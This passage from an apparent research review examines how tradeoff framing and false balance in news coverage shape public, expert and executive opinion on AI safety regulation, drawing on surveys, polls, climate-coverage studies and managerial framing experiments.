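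It is sensible to want more protection when it seems cheaper or likely to save more lives, if the information is right. A reader who believes an exaggerated claim about how long AI safety tests take will want less testing than the facts justify. Even the 1918 result was a doubtful guide to 2020, and the researchers told participants at the end of the study that the two pandemics differed in important ways.

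In *Policy Views in a Pandemic*, Hayashi, Morikawa and colleagues (2026) showed adults in Japan a short statement and a chart, much like an item on television news, about a single outcome of the pandemic. For example, some learned that Covid-19 deaths had risen over time, and others that Japan's economy had recovered slowly. The researchers did not tell participants anything about the cost of protection. The main survey, in February 2024, collected 15,600 responses.

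Participants rated, from 1 to 5, whether a future government should prioritize controlling infections or economic and social life. Bad news about infections moved the average 0.11 points towards controlling infections, and bad economic news moved it 0.15 points the other way. Good economic news also moved it towards the economy, by 0.08 points, although a healthy economy would seem to need less help. Hayashi and colleagues suggest that any mention of the economy may have made people think more about possible losses. Two weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect any of these effects.

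Hayashi and colleagues looked for the reason in a second survey, of 4,400 new participants in 2025. Participants estimated how many more people would be unemployed, and how many fewer would die, if a state of emergency lasted 16 months instead of 10. Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the number of jobs they thought would be lost for each death avoided. Bad economic news moved people's priorities by 0.19 points but left this ratio almost unchanged. Bad news about infections lowered the ratio, but that explained only a small part of the change in priorities. The researchers concluded that the facts had mainly changed how much people cared about each goal.

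That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The measured tradeoff covered only jobs and deaths, so if someone came to believe that restrictions would cause more loneliness or harm children's education, the researchers would have counted it as a change in priorities. The results don't contradict those of Settele and Shupe, who gave people evidence about the tradeoff itself. Together, the two experiments suggest that a business article could reduce support for AI safety by exaggerating how much safety would slow growth, or by keeping the reader's attention on growth. The second effect may fade within weeks, although reading business news every day would keep renewing it.

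Presenting the two goals as complementary doesn't reliably raise support for protective measures. *Complementary or Competing Frames* (Knapp, Smith and Motta, 2022) tested a message that emphasised the harm Covid-19 did to both health and the economy. In a pilot study, American conservatives who read it became more supportive of measures against the virus. The effect disappeared in a larger, preregistered follow-up, possibly because opinion was already so polarised.

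### Safety or innovation

In the largest experiment that sets AI safety against innovation, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random and picked the one they preferred from each pair. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers calculate how much each feature affects the choice, because differences in the other features even out over many pairs.

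Each proposal in this study would strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI". Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. For example, a participant might have to choose between a national government plan for safety and an international industry plan for innovation. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

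Safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times as large as the effect of either of the other two features. These figures understate how often people preferred safety when they had to choose between it and innovation, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of the pairs. Safety won about 61% of the remaining pairs.

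The gap was 22 points in the United Kingdom, 21 in Germany, 17 in the United States, 14 in South Africa and 9 in Brazil. It was only 3 points in India and 1 in China, both too small to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology. Across all the countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, while political ideology made little difference.

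The design forced a tradeoff between safety and innovation because no proposal could strengthen both, so it can't show how many people think the two goals conflict. But participants also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, so they could approve of both kinds. Safety proposals scored only about 0.2 points higher on average than innovation proposals, which also scored above the neutral midpoint. As in Michigan, many people who picked one goal also liked the other.

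The choice was also milder than a typical tradeoff claim, because the proposals contained no claim that safety would slow innovation, or by how much. They were all proposals for regulation, which many people may see as a way to prevent harm, so regulating AI for the sake of innovation may have seemed odd. A question about how to spend public money on AI could have produced a smaller gap.

### The preferences of better-off people

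Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people by social position, which may matter more for business news. The 1,632 people in their "elite" group had high education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, while the 6,446 people in the comparison group had none of these. Both groups preferred safety to innovation, but the preference was 8.5 percentage points weaker in the elite group.

Better-off people's preference for having governments rather than technology firms write AI rules was 8.6 points stronger than the comparison group's, so they don't simply side with the technology industry. A manager may want innovation and also think that companies should not write their own rules.

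The elite gap should be interpreted cautiously because Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance. The mix of countries may explain part of the gap. About 48% of the Indian participants had high incomes, compared with roughly 13% in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. If Indians make up a large part of the elite group, the weak preference for safety in India would lower the group's average even if rich and poor people within each country agreed. The elite group is also not a sample of executives or officials. The survey did not measure how much business news participants read, so the gap is not evidence that business coverage made people favour innovation.

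### American polls on AI

American pollsters have asked voters more directly what they would give up for AI safety. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China". This is the race form of the tradeoff. In a March 2025 survey by the same company, a majority supported stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

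Most voters in the 2025 survey also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI. A journalist who saw only that result could report that voters want to win the race, while one who saw only the forced choice could report that they would rather be safe. Many of the voters hold both views. Change Research has a commercial interest in such findings, since its article invites readers to sign up for its data portal and a surprising result attracts more readers.

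*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) contains a series of forced choices that the AI Policy Institute put to 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Required or voluntary review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% |
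| Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

The choice between safety review and AI opportunity comes closest to the tradeoff frame. The 78% result is less informative because the alternative was so unattractive. The mandatory standards would prevent AI from evading human control or being used to make biological weapons, while the alternative was no regulation, with all responsibility for illegal activity left to users, which many opponents of strict AI laws would also reject.

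The institute describes its research as independent, but its report also argues for binding rules. The report has "safety majority" in its title and presents the results as a guide for lawmakers deciding on AI policy. That is a reason to look closely at the alternatives respondents were given, but not to dismiss their answers. Lundgren and Tallberg used much more neutral wording and found a result in the same direction.

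The institute's questions about data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, show that leaving out an option can increase support for a ban. When voters had to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to follow safety and security rules, support for the ban fell by 19 percentage points to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated data centre.

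Most voters chose to keep data centres out in the first pair, but many of them apparently objected to the lack of rules. A newspaper that reported only that pair would leave this out. The regulated option also included transparency and help for workers, such as retraining, so safety was not its only appeal.

### Which side does the frame help?

In these surveys, forcing people to choose between safety and innovation mostly led them to favor safety, contrary to the usual worry that the tradeoff frame makes people give up safety for innovation. This fits the Program for Public Consultation's finding that Americans could accept the argument about lost innovation and still support regulation. A headline that sets safety against innovation may remind many readers that they would choose safety.

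These AI surveys don't show that the frame increases support for safety, because none of them compared a tradeoff question with the same question without the tradeoff. None of them added a "both" option to a choice between safety and innovation, either. An experiment could do this by combining the methods from Georgia and Italy. Half the participants would choose between safety and innovation, and the other half would choose from the four answers used in Georgia, including "both are important, but safety should come first". Within each half, some would read about protecting people in ways that limit innovation, and others about protecting innovation in ways that reduce safety.

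If most people chose one of the "both" answers and the wording didn't change which goal they put first, the main problem with the tradeoff frame would be that it leaves out "both" as an option. If the wording changed which goal they put first even with all four answers available, the frame would also change how much weight they give to safety. The researchers should run the experiment on managers as well as the public, given the elite gap.

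Forced-choice results could mislead politicians in either direction. A politician who reads that voters prefer safety review to AI opportunity by 69% to 19% may overestimate how much they would give up for it. Support for the environment shrank when people had to consider direct costs, and in the United States it fell below support for economic growth after the financial crisis. Support for AI safety could also fall if a particular law threatened a large local employer. A politician who reads that most voters want to stay ahead of China may conclude that they would accept weak rules to do so, although the majority in the Change Research poll chose stricter ones.

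## Does giving both sides equal room mislead readers about experts?

An article that quotes one expert on each side of a question can make readers think experts are more divided than they are. In experiments, this happened when nearly all the experts agreed, but hardly at all when they were split. Most research on false balance concerns news about climate change, which specialists almost unanimously agree humans are causing. AI specialists agree on some questions and differ sharply on others, so giving both sides equal room can be fair in one article about AI and misleading in another.

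### Climate news since 1988

The best-known evidence of false balance comes from Boykoff and Boykoff's *Balance as bias* (2004). They found 3,543 news stories about global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including The Wall Street Journal, and coded 636 of them. Of the coded stories, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of articles |
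|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 52.7% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on human causes | 35.3% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |
| Human causes only | 5.9% |

By then, the United Nations panel that reviews climate research had concluded with growing confidence that humans were contributing to climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff therefore argued that the balanced articles misinformed readers, although the journalists had followed the ordinary rules of fair reporting. In 1988 and 1989, the vast majority of articles had emphasised human causes. Balanced coverage became the norm in 1990, around the time a small group of sceptics began to appear in the news and government officials overtook scientists as the most cited sources.

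The Wall Street Journal published only about 5% of the articles, so the study provides little evidence about business media. Boykoff and Boykoff also counted articles but did not measure what readers believed. An earlier post on the blog Inkstain objected that Americans had repeatedly accepted in surveys that greenhouse gases were changing the climate, regardless of what newspapers printed.

The study also measured coverage of what to do about global warming. Of 367 articles on that subject, 78.2% gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary steps and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff called this bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that immediate and mandatory action was necessary. This second charge of bias is much less convincing. Part of their evidence of agreement is a treaty signed by governments, and the choice between voluntary and mandatory limits on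 emissions also depends on who pays and how much people care about future generations, on which climate scientists have no special authority. Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had misreported the science but criticises the paper for merging what the science says with what ought to be done.

In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) repeated the count of articles about causes, this time covering 2005 to 2019. The team included Maxwell Boykoff, a co-author of the original paper. They coded 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, of which 2,662 took a position on the causes of climate change. About 90% of those presented humans as the main cause, 6% gave natural causes equal weight, and 4% denied or played down the human role.

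The 2004 finding therefore no longer describes print coverage of climate science. Balanced accounts made up 6.9% of the relevant articles in The New York Times and 3.9% in The Washington Post, two of the newspapers in the original study. Other researchers had still cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a current problem. McAllister and colleagues ask them to stop making blanket statements about balance. The newer study included letters and editorials, which the original did not, so news stories alone may have improved even more.

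Some conservative newspapers were less accurate. The accurate share was 71% at Canada's National Post, 71% at Australia's Daily Telegraph and Sunday Telegraph, and 73% at Britain's Daily Mail and Mail on Sunday, compared with 97% at the Toronto Star. Accuracy across all the newspapers fell to 82% in 2010, after hackers released climate scientists' emails, and peaked at 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris climate agreement. The sample did not include The Wall Street Journal or any other financial newspaper, so it does not show whether the press that managers read recovered too.

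### Two comments and a full count

These studies show how often journalists balanced their articles, but not whether balance misleads readers. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, using real panels of experts. All participants saw exactly how many experts held each view, information that newspaper readers seldom have.

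The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of leading American economists whether they agree with a statement. For one experiment, Koehler chose two statements on which nearly all the economists agreed and two that divided them.

| Statement | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
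| Letting taxi fares rise when demand is high makes consumers better off | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Each of the 393 participants saw one statement with its three percentages. About half also read two short comments, labeled as coming from an economist who agreed with the statement and one who disagreed. Everyone then rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of another 20 economists would agree with the statement.

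The right answers depended only on the percentages. For the carbon tax, the chance that two economists share an opinion is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. For the minimum wage it is about 35%. Yet people who had also read the comments saw less difference between the statements most economists agreed on and the divisive ones than people who had seen only the percentages. Nearly all of this change came from their lower estimates of the consensus on the agreed statements.

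Koehler also asked whether the economists agreed enough for governments to use their opinion as a guide to policy. For the carbon tax and taxi fares, people who had read the comments were less likely to think so. The order of the comments also affected the answers, which averaged 3.25 on a five-point scale when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the critic's did.

These effects were real but small. The comments' effect on how well people distinguished agreement from division accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their answers. It was unclear whether the comments changed people's predictions about 20 further economists, the most concrete of the three questions. The comments may have weakened people's general impression of agreement more than their grasp of the numbers.

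Koehler ran three similar experiments using film critics' reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, and estimated each film's overall score from 0 to 100. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good but were divided about the other five. Some participants also read an excerpt from each film's most positive review and one from its most negative.

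| Experiment | Gap between good and mediocre films, counts only | Gap with two opposing excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 35.4 points | 34.3 points |
| 1b | 33.2 points | 32.8 points |
| 1c | 35.1 points | 30.5 points |

The gap barely changed in the first two experiments. Koehler's main measure corrects for how widely each person spreads their ratings, and on it the effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. Only the last experiment required participants to rate each excerpt before scoring the film, which kept them from skipping the excerpts. Quotations are usually the liveliest part of a newspaper story and the state of expert opinion is background, so ordinary readers may respond more like the participants in that experiment.

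Participants in the last experiment who had read opposing excerpts also thought the critics agreed much less in general. Some of that is understandable, because they had just read ten pairs of reviews that contradicted each other. But they had also seen the counts, which showed that most critics liked the good films.

Koehler suggests several explanations. People may fail to discount a plausible argument even when they know hardly any experts accept it. They may picture the disagreement as one person against another and forget that many more experts support one side. Or the conflict itself may make them feel that nobody knows. His experiments don't show which explanation is right, and he did not test scientific subjects or people with strong opinions. Other researchers tested newspaper articles about the discredited link between vaccines and autism, and found that readers of balanced articles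 thought experts were more divided and less certain. Koehler notes that some studies on other subjects had mixed results.

The two dissenting comments on the agreed statements also show how easily a reader can misunderstand what an expert disputes. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares wrote that higher fares were "probably a good policy" but that some people would lose. The economist who disagreed about the carbon tax thought climate change was too big a problem for any feasible tax to solve. A reader might wrongly conclude that the first opposed flexible fares and the second was unconcerned about climate change.

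### From denying the problem to stressing the cost

As newspapers stopped giving equal room to people who denied climate change, opponents of climate policy increasingly used other arguments. In CIRES's *Majority of climate change news coverage now accurate* (2021), a press release from an environmental research institute in Colorado, Boykoff describes a shift from denial towards undermining support for particular policies. In *Discourses of climate delay*, Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020) sorted these arguments into 12 types in four groups. People who use them accept that the climate is changing but justify doing little about it. Debates about AI include arguments closely resembling those in each group.

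| Group | Example about climate | Similar argument about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasise the downsides | Climate protection must not endanger prosperity and jobs | Safety rules will stifle innovation |
| Redirect responsibility | If we cut our emissions, other countries will increase theirs | If we slow down, China will win |
| Push weaker solutions | Governments should rely on voluntary measures | Companies' own commitments are enough |
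| Surrender | The necessary changes are scarcely imaginable | Nobody can slow the technology down |

The tradeoff frame is much more like these arguments than like denial. A critic who warns that regulation could stifle innovation can still believe that AI is dangerous, just as a minister who worries about jobs can still accept that the planet is warming. The version of the frame about costs matches the arguments about downsides, and the version about a race matches what Lamb and colleagues call the "free rider" excuse.

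The good news about climate coverage has limited implications for AI, because McAllister and colleagues coded only what an article conveyed about the causes of warming. A newspaper could score 100% on their measure by correctly saying that humans are warming the planet, and still present every climate policy as a threat to jobs and the economy. Boykoff and Boykoff's measure of articles about climate action came closer to the tradeoff frame, but the newer study did not repeat it.

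Arguments about cost are also harder to judge than denial. Lamb and colleagues admit that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may use them in good faith. They consider an argument about costs a delaying tactic when it leaves out the harm a policy would prevent and the benefits it might bring. The same test is useful for AI articles. An article that gives the cost of a safety rule but never mentions accidents would fail, but a writer who weighs both could oppose the rule and still pass.

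Some claims about cost are wrong, and a journalist can check them. Lamb and colleagues quote a British minister who said that a tax on flying would hit hard-working families, although it is one of the green taxes that fall most heavily on the rich. The researchers based their list of arguments on their own knowledge of the debate, then refined it using testimony to legislators in Massachusetts and selected news articles. The list is therefore evidence that the arguments exist, but not of how common they are in the press.

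*Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) reviewed how researchers tell honest concern from deliberate obstruction. The researchers mostly looked at whether a speaker gains from delay, whether the speaker's actions match their words, and what the speaker has said in the past. An AI company that praises safety in public but pays lobbyists to fight every safety bill would look suspicious because its actions don't match its words, though its intent wouldn't show whether its claims are true.

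Journalists' choice of sources can also favour one side, even when no article gives both sides equal room. Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, collected 1,768 press releases about climate change from 1985 to 2013 (Climate Social Science Network, 2020) and used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and USA Today had picked up. About 14% of the releases that opposed climate action or denied the science received coverage, compared with about 7% of those that supported action, according to Brown University's *Anti-climate action statements get more visibility in news coverage, study finds* (2020).

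Supporters still dominated the coverage because only one release in ten opposed action. If the other nine all supported it, 14 opposing releases and 63 supporting ones would have been covered out of every thousand issued. Opponents would then have had 18% of the coverage with 10% of the releases, which is more than their share but far from equal room. Releases from business groups and trade associations were also covered relatively often, at 16%, compared with only 2.9% for those from organisations that specialise in science and technology.

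Wetts thinks journalists felt obliged to include opposing voices. They may instead have found unusual statements more newsworthy, as when a company disagrees with the rest of its industry. Her category of opponents combines people who denied the science with people who disliked a policy, so the figures don't show which group drew the coverage. For AI, the figure for business groups may matter most. If reporters treat AI press releases in the same way, a trade association's warning about lost innovation is more likely to reach readers than a laboratory's description of a new safety test. Nobody appears to have repeated the study with AI.

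### What AI experts agree about

Giving both sides equal room misleads readers only if expert opinion is lopsided. McAllister and colleagues cite research in which 97% of relevant scientists agree that humans contribute to climate change. AI researchers agree far less than that on most questions.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, with answers from 4,260 people who had published AI research. They answered in June and July 2024, and AI has advanced a great deal since. Only about 5% of those invited completed the survey, so people with strong views may be overrepresented.

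The researchers largely agreed about the overall balance. In the survey, 87% said that AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater, a split nearly as lopsided as the economists' opinion on taxi fares. An article that gave equal room to a researcher who thinks the benefits are greater and one who thinks the risks are greater would exaggerate the disagreement and favour the pessimist, so false balance about AI can make the danger look larger as well as smaller.

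The surveyed researchers were divided on other questions. About 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. AGI usually means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, though the survey didn't define it. Opinion was about as divided as it was among the economists on automation and wages, where the opposing comments did little harm. A reporter who quotes one researcher on each side gives a reasonable picture, although it leaves out the quarter who took neither side.

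O'Donovan and colleagues also asked people for their single biggest worry about AI. Existential risk, such as human extinction, was named by 3%, and the difficulty of aligning or controlling AI by another 4%. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%) were more common answers. Only 1% were most worried that progress might slow down, even though opponents of regulation often raise that danger.

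Some of the 97% of researchers who didn't name existential risk may still worry about it, because the question asked only for their greatest worry. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here, so a journalist would be wrong to present the two surveys as a dispute between camps of researchers.

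Researchers disagree about whether such probabilities mean anything. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, who took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it, objects that the questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four different wordings produced similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from one odd question, but it doesn't show that the respondents had any sound basis for their numbers.

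People who study AI risks are more worried. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. Five risks remained above 10% when the experts assumed practical safeguards were in place.

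The panel was not a cross-section of AI researchers, and people willing to rate 24 dangers over three rounds probably worry more than most. "Catastrophe" also had a broad meaning, which included both the death of more than a million people and a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm might not be equivalent and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

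The panel put competition between AI developers or countries among the most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe, because a race may lead them to release unsafe systems. Writers who use the race form of the tradeoff frame treat the same competition as a reason to be less cautious. An article that mentions the race only as an argument against safety rules leaves out that many specialists consider the race itself dangerous.

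Saeri's panel and O'Donovan's respondents don't necessarily contradict each other, because a researcher may expect enormous benefits from AI and also see a 10% chance of a disaster that costs $100 billion. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by Bao and colleagues in which 40.9% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. They were the largest group, while 20.6% were simply positive. An article that quotes one enthusiast and one pessimist therefore leaves out the most common view. This differs from false balance, because readers would get the wrong idea of what a typical scientist thinks even if the two people quoted represented equally large groups.

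### Is there a risk, and is this law wise?

Experts can agree about a danger and disagree about what to do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives an example on an unusual subject, AI systems that could have experiences of their own. It reports how about 250 AI researchers rated possible responses on a scale from −2 to 2, where negative numbers mean disagreement.

| Response | Researchers' average |
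|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 0.79 |
| Governments should regulate now | −0.09 |
| Governments should regulate once such systems exist or are close | −0.10 |
| Governments should ban such systems | −0.91 |
| Governments should never regulate them | −1.17 |

The researchers clearly rejected doing nothing and mostly wanted safeguards. Their answers on regulating now averaged close to zero because they disagreed, with responses spread across almost the whole scale, rather than because they were indifferent. An article could fairly balance one quotation for immediate regulation with one against it, but not one for safeguards with one for permanent inaction.

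Surveys about AI in general have also found some support for caution. O'Donovan and colleagues report that AI experts surveyed by the Pew Research Center shared the public's desire for more regulation. They also cite a survey of 475 members of a large association of AI researchers, in which 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. Respondents had to choose between the two, so the result probably exaggerates how sharply they would separate them. Experts who want more regulation may also oppose a particular bill. A researcher might want mandatory tests but think the bill before Congress requires useless ones.

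Business articles often place these different questions side by side. A story about a bill that would require outside tests of powerful AI models might quote a computer scientist who says, "These systems could cause a catastrophe," and an investor who replies, "This bill would crush small companies." Both could be right, because one is describing a danger and the other the bill's effect on companies. But the story's layout presents them as opponents, so a reader may conclude that experts are split over whether AI is dangerous.

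Suppose that 90 of 100 specialists think the danger is serious. Of those 90, 45 support the bill and 45 oppose it because they think it would prevent few accidents or cost too much. The remaining ten see no serious danger and also oppose the bill. The specialists are then split 45 to 55 on the bill, so one quotation from each side fairly summarizes their opinion of it. But readers who take the same two quotations as a summary of opinion about the danger will think the specialists are evenly divided, when the split is 90 to 10. That mistake can affect decisions unrelated to the bill, such as whether an executive cuts the budget for testing.

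The same confusion can help supporters of a law. An activist who knows that 90 specialists see a serious danger may claim that experts overwhelmingly want the bill, even though most of them oppose it. Inkstain found essentially the same mistake in Boykoff and Boykoff's paper, which treated agreement about global warming as agreement about mandatory action.

Revell's Fox Business headline could lead readers to the executive's mistake, since the critics it mentions object to regulation and take no position on the danger. Whether the headline is false balance about regulation depends on how many qualified people think such rules would slow innovation, which none of these surveys reports. The qualified people would include AI researchers, who know how long a test takes, but also economists, who know more about how companies respond to rules, and lawyers, who know more about what a bill would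 require.

The organisers of the economist panel that Koehler used in his experiment could start by asking its members whether a particular testing requirement would noticeably reduce the number of new AI products within five years, and separately whether the requirement's benefits would exceed its costs. If the economists split as they did over the minimum wage, journalists could fairly quote one from each side. If 90% gave the same answer, routinely quoting the other 10% would mislead readers, whichever side that minority took.

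## Do frames and business news change what executives decide?

Wording affects managers' choices in experiments, though often only slightly, and companies tend to change strategy after bad press. Neither finding comes from research on AI, but both give some idea of how much a tradeoff headline could change a decision about AI safety and which other pressures might outweigh it.

### Are managers immune to framing?

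*Breaking the frame* (Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues, 1999) reports two experiments on strategic decisions. In the first, final-year management students read a detailed business scenario worded either positively or negatively. Some chose a strategy and then drew a causal map, a diagram of the factors in a decision with arrows from causes to effects. Others drew the map before choosing. The wording swayed only the students who chose first. In the second experiment, the researchers found the same pattern among senior managers, using a scenario that closely resembled a dilemma their organisation was facing.

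A map may help because it restores what the wording left out. Someone deciding how long to test the imaginary bill-paying assistant would draw one arrow from longer tests to a later launch and another from longer tests to fewer wrong payments, which a headline about delay omits.

Wright and Goodwin (2002) disputed both conclusions in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*. They removed the effect in students by telling them to think harder, and found no effect in people with managerial experience. Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues (2002) reanalysed Wright and Goodwin's data in *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making*, and replied that the alternative decision-tree method had confused people without removing the bias.

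Wright and Goodwin also noticed that experienced people tried to avoid risks and create new strategies, which the original task did not allow. So a manager who reads an article that frames AI risk as a tradeoff between a quick launch and a safe one may look for a third plan, such as better automated tests, where a student would just pick one of the two.

A newer and much larger study supports a middle position. In *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, Mayiwar (2025) gave 1,337 Norwegian professionals versions of the disease problem adapted to working life. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (strongly favor the safe option) to 9 (strongly favor the risky one).

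| Participants | Decision | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 271 financial advisers | Pension investment | 3.16 | 3.48 |
| 237 local government staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.30 | 4.70 |
| 239 hospital staff, mostly leaders | Layoffs | 4.11 | 4.44 |
| 590 employees and leaders from many organisations | Salary negotiation | 3.28 | 3.61 |

All four groups took more risk when the outcomes were losses, as prospect theory predicts. But the differences were only about 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations, compared with about 0.60 for the original disease problem, and every average stayed on the safe side of the scale. A second analysis, comparing the evidence for an effect with the evidence for none, was inconclusive in each group. The design may also have hidden part of the effect, because everyone answered both versions and some people probably noticed that the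 options were the same and repeated their answer.

Researchers would need about 1,000 participants to detect an effect that small by comparing two separate groups. That may be why smaller experiments on managers have had conflicting results.

Half of Mayiwar's participants decided on behalf of a client or colleague instead of themselves, and this made no consistent difference to the framing effect. Executives who decide how thoroughly to test an AI product also take risks for other people, and this responsibility may not make them less susceptible to framing. Professional training may not help much either. *The susceptibility of management accountants to framing bias*, a survey of practising accountants in several countries, found them about as prone to framing as other populations, despite their comparatively strong preference for basing decisions on evidence.

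However, few of these people run companies. Hodgkinson, Burkhard and colleagues (2023) note in their review, *The Heuristics and Biases of Top Managers*, that most research on the subject concerns overconfidence. This is a separate problem for AI safety, because an overconfident chief executive can underestimate the chance of an accident without reading any news.

### Targets and odds

March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, compared decision theory, in which a manager should weigh each possible outcome by its probability, with how executives treat risk. They concluded that managers are quite insensitive to estimates of probability, pay particular attention to critical performance targets, and distinguish sharply between taking risks and gambling.

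If that is still true, a manager might hear that longer tests would cut the chance of a serious incident from 5% to 2% and treat both as unlikely. The manager is less likely to dismiss a launch delayed past the end of the quarter, because somebody set that date as a target and will ask about it. News about missed release dates therefore gives managers more of the kind of information they already act on. Their attention to targets could also favour safety if the board set a safety target, such as releasing no product with more than a 2% chance of a serious incident.

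The third conclusion suggests another way executives could overlook a risk. An executive who sees a launch as a judgement backed by skill, rather than a bet, may not feel that odds apply to it.

### Threats and opportunities

Business news often describes AI as an opportunity or a threat. Dutton and Jackson proposed in 1987 that managers sort ambiguous events into these two categories, and that the category influences how they respond. A threat suggests likely losses and little control. Their follow-up, *Discerning threats and opportunities* (1988), identified the characteristics managers associate with each category and then showed experimentally that an issue's characteristics lead people to see it as one or the other. Journalists presumably can't make managers accept whichever label they choose, since managers also look at the issue itself.

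Later tests found mixed support for the idea that categorising an issue as a threat or an opportunity changes what organisations do. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats had the predicted effects on companies' actions but opportunities did not.

One predicted effect is threat rigidity, in which an organisation under threat falls back on its core activities and avoids anything new. Zürn, Buder and Unfried (2024), in *Market disruption, innovation, and uncertainty*, tested it on 150 Americans recruited online. Each person read six business scenarios in which a change in the law, demand or competition created a threat or an opportunity, and decided whether the company should innovate. They chose to innovate in 72% of the opportunities and 65% of the threats. In a second experiment, new participants first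 rated how much they would regret a failed innovation, and the figures were 77% and 58%. The rating probably widened the gap by making them think about failure.

The participants were members of the public, not managers, and the threats and opportunities were different events rather than the same event described in two ways. The experiments therefore can't show what happens when two journalists describe the same AI law in different terms.

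Evidence from real companies is also mixed. In a well-known study, Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a reluctance to invest, from routine rigidity, a reluctance to change how a company works. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate his findings with data from book retailers and telecommunications companies and found "important anomalies". FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

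It isn't clear whether threat rigidity would help or hurt AI safety. The tradeoff frame presents rivals as the threat when it describes a race, and safety rules as the threat when it describes a cost. Managers who read the same article might also respond differently if they feel threatened and fall back on their company's usual habits. An AI lab used to releasing a model every few months would keep up its pace, while a bank used to approving new software slowly would put off its AI project.

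### After bad press

The most relevant research on real news concerns criticism of particular companies. *Burr under the saddle* (2013), by Bednar, Boivie and Prince, followed 250 large American companies over four years. According to the University of Illinois, where Bednar taught, the study used software to rate how favourable about 40,000 articles were. Companies that received more negative coverage later made larger changes to their strategy.

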